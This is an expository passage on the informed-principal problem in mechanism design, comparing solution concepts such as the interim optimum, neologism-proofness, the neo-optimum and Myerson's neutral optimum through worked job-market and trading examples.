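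The company with two equal owners, where a half is worth 0 or 3 to the principal and 1 or 2 to the agent, illustrates the test. Suppose the principal's value is 0 with probability 0.6. If the owners trade at a price of 1, she gains 1 when her value is 0 and 2 when it is 3. In another mechanism, she sells her half at 1.2 when her value is 0 and buys his at 1.3 when it is 3, so she gains 1.2 and 1.7. Both mechanisms are ex-ante optimal, with an average gain of 1.4.

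| Probability that the principal's value is 0 | Best attainable average | Average of payoffs 1 and 2 | Average of payoffs 1.2 and 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

The payoffs 1 and 2 pass the test at every belief, but 1.2 and 1.7 fail it when the belief is one half. At that belief, a single price of 1.25 leaves both types of agent just willing to take part and gives the principal 1.25 or 1.75, depending on the principal's type. Both types of principal prefer this to 1.2 and 1.7. The theorem therefore determines the average payoff, while the test also determines how the principal's types divide it.

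A mechanism M that passes the test is strongly neologism-proof, because a rival that benefited some types in the support of a belief and hurt none of the others would give a higher average payoff than M at that belief. For the converse, suppose M fails the test. Then some mechanism feasible at a belief q gives a higher average payoff than M at q.

1. Add a fee that depends only on the principal's type and averages zero at q. A suitable fee makes every type better off than under M, and the agents' average payments stay the same.
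2. The fee may tempt some type s to claim to be another type, t. If so, replace the terms for s with an average of the terms for s and t, weighted by their probabilities, and transfer the probability of t to s. Agents with private values care only about average terms, so their incentives don't change. Type s does at least as well as before, because she liked the terms for t better than her own.
3. Each such replacement removes one type from the belief, so the process ends. It leaves a belief and a feasible mechanism that every remaining type prefers to M, so M is not strongly neologism-proof.

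The auxiliary game used for strong solutions shows that a mechanism M that passes the test is also an equilibrium. If any type of principal gained by proposing an alternative, that alternative would give the principal a higher average payoff than M at the resulting belief, which the test rules out.

The theorem can fail without transfers. Koessler and Skreta give an example with several agents in which some types of principal would abandon the ex-ante optimal communication device.

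### The interim optimum

Skreta and Koessler developed another criterion for principals like the adviser. A mechanism is an *interim optimum* if it is feasible at the prior and no rival mechanism is feasible at some belief and strictly better for every principal type to which that belief gives positive probability. The belief doesn't have to preserve the prior odds. They prove that an interim optimum always exists in their setting and is always an equilibrium.

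In the original adviser example, the client's estimate could be 2/3, and an adviser who revealed nothing would then earn 3 whether the project was good or bad. At least one type of adviser must therefore earn 3 in an interim optimum. At a prior of 1/6, that must be the adviser with the good project. The best test that meets this requirement passes every good project and one bad project in ten, and it earns the adviser 0.75 on average instead of 1.

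The existence result relies on the principal being unable to falsify the information. In the job market, where a worker who knows her productivity proposes terms to an employer, no interim optimum exists. An employer who is certain that a worker has productivity 2 will pay a wage of 2 with no task. No mechanism feasible at the prior gives the more productive worker as much, so this offer blocks every such mechanism. The definition ignores that the less productive worker would like the same offer.

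### Neologisms and the neo-optimum

A *neologism* is a deviation together with a belief that is consistent with who gains from it. Joseph Farrell introduced the idea in 1993 for games of costless talk. Given a prior and a list of payoffs to the principal's types, a neologism consists of a rival list and a belief at which that rival list is feasible, where

- at least one type gains from the rival;
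- the belief gives zero probability to types who lose;
- the belief keeps the prior odds among types who gain, and doesn't raise the odds of an indifferent type relative to theirs.

An agent would reach such a belief by Bayes' rule if every type of principal who gained from the proposal made it, no type who lost did, and indifferent types made it with some probability. Ideally, the principal would have a feasible mechanism that no neologism threatens, but often none exists.

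Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) therefore relax the requirement. They consider payoff lists without neologisms, whether feasible or not, and take limits of such lists. A *neo-optimum* is a feasible mechanism that gives every type at least its payoff in one of these limits.

In the job market, a worker's productivity is 1 or 2, and the probability of high productivity is 3/4. The less productive worker's payoff is u₁ and the more productive worker's is u₂. The separating contract pays them 1 and 1.5 respectively, and the pooling wage is 1.75.

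1. Find the lists without neologisms. The separating payoffs are feasible at every belief, so they provide a neologism against any list with u₁ below 1 or u₂ below 1.5. Pooling is feasible at the prior, so it provides one against any other list that pays neither worker more than 1.75.
2. Consider the deviations that only the more productive worker would gain from. An employer who is certain of high productivity will pay a wage of 2 for a task of level 2 − u₁. This leaves the less productive worker indifferent and pays the more productive one 1 + u₁/2, so it is a neologism whenever u₂ is lower than that. Pooling itself fails here, because 1 + 1.75/2 = 1.875.
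3. Take limits. The lists (1, 1.76), (1, 1.751) and so on have no neologisms, and they approach (1, 1.75).
4. Compare the feasible mechanisms with these limits. Pooling pays 1.75 to both workers, which is at least as much as (1, 1.75). No other feasible mechanism pays the more productive worker 1.75, and every limit that a feasible mechanism could match requires it. Pooling is the only neo-optimum.

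If the probability is 1/4, the pooling wage is 1.25 and feasible payoffs can't add up to more than 2.5. The separating payoffs, 1 and 1.5, reach that total and have no neologism. Any other feasible list pays one of the workers less than the separating contract does, so separating is the only neo-optimum. Pooling would pay more on average, 1.25 instead of 1.125, but a more productive worker wouldn't accept 1.25 when she can secure 1.5. At a probability of exactly one half, the neo-optimal payoffs range from the separating to the pooling ones.

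Mylovanov and Tröger prove that every neo-optimum is an equilibrium. A neo-optimum at one prior is also an equilibrium at any other prior where it is feasible, as long as both priors give every type positive probability. The separating contract is an example.

Every neutral optimum is a neo-optimum, because blocking payoffs by neologisms, when done by some margin, satisfies Myerson's four conditions. A neo-optimum therefore exists whenever Myerson's existence theorem applies, and it is easier to find than a neutral optimum.

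Like the neutral optimum, it doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each type's payoff, whereas the ex-ante optimum does. Take a seller who knows how well her good suits the buyer, with these values:

| | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the seller | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits him badly | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Suits him well | 4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If the seller always sells at 3.5, she gains 2.5 when the good suits the buyer badly and 3.5 when it suits him well. If she always collects 3 but delivers only when the good suits him well, she gains 3 in both cases. Both outcomes are equilibria. Always selling is the only neo-optimum, and it also has the higher average gain, 3.25 compared with 3. But if we multiply the payoffs of the seller with the badly suited good by 4, the averages become 5.125 and 5.25, and the second outcome becomes the ex-ante optimum. This rescaling doesn't change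 any type's preferences, and the neo-optimum stays the same.

### What the 2026 proof settled

Myerson's neutral optimum and the criteria for private values developed separately, and how they were related remained an open question for more than three decades after Maskin and Tirole's work of 1990. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) proved that in private-values settings every neutral optimum is strongly neologism-proof. Their result requires independent types, finitely many types and outcomes, and a rule that strictly satisfies all the agents' conditions. They originally included the proof in the 2025 paper.

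The proof uses the fact that every neutral optimum is a neo-optimum. With private values, the neo-optima are exactly the interim optima, which are the same as the strongly neologism-proof mechanisms. So when payoffs are linear in money, every neutral optimum is also ex-ante optimal.

The hard part is showing that a neologism exists whenever a rival blocks a mechanism in the interim sense. The payoffs of 1.2 and 1.7 in the company example illustrate the method. At a belief of one half, a price of 1.25 pays both types of principal more, so it blocks these payoffs. But it isn't a neologism, because the agent should keep his prior of 0.6 when both types gain.

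The proposal becomes a neologism if, 2% of the time, the principal with value 0 buys the agent's half, as the principal with value 3 always does, and the believed probability of value 0 rises to 0.51 to match. The agent still sells half the time and buys half the time, so his incentives are the same. The principal with value 0 now earns 1.2 and is indifferent, while the principal with value 3 still gains 0.05. Bayes' rule gives this belief if the principal with value 3 always makes the proposal and the principal with value 0 makes it 69% of the time.

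With many types, each such change can tempt other types to imitate, and most of the proof is about preventing this. The argument needs private values because the agents must not care which type of principal offers which terms.

### The case for and against the intuitive criterion

In the job market model, the intuitive criterion selects the separating contract for every prior, and this is the worst equilibrium for the workers. The neutral optimum and the neo-optimum rule out any mechanism when another feasible mechanism gives every type a higher payoff.

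Mylovanov and Tröger defend these concepts with a standard assumption of mechanism design, that the designer can also suggest how to play the mechanism. A worker who proposes pooling could therefore tell the employer to keep his prior belief. Since ordinary mechanism design assumes that an uninformed principal gets her favourite equilibrium, it would be odd to assume that an informed principal gets her worst.

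The case for the intuitive criterion is that it requires less cooperation. The employer needs only to recognise that some workers would lose from a proposal whatever he believed, and doesn't have to accept the worker's account of how to reason. Pooling is also open to objection because a more productive worker can break away by proposing a wage of 1.95 with task level 0.3.

But if the employer expects the more productive workers to make that proposal, he should conclude that anyone asking for the pooling wage has productivity 1, and pay only 1. The less productive worker would then prefer to copy the proposal, which gives her 1.65, so it no longer identifies the more productive worker. On this reasoning, the pooling equilibrium is a better prediction when most workers are highly productive. An equilibrium concept that George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proposed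 in 1993 gives the same answer when workers can signal only through education.

The prediction still depends on the employer keeping his prior belief when he sees the pooling proposal. If employers have learned from experience to treat such proposals as a bad sign, a single worker can't change their minds by making a speech, and the separating contract persists.
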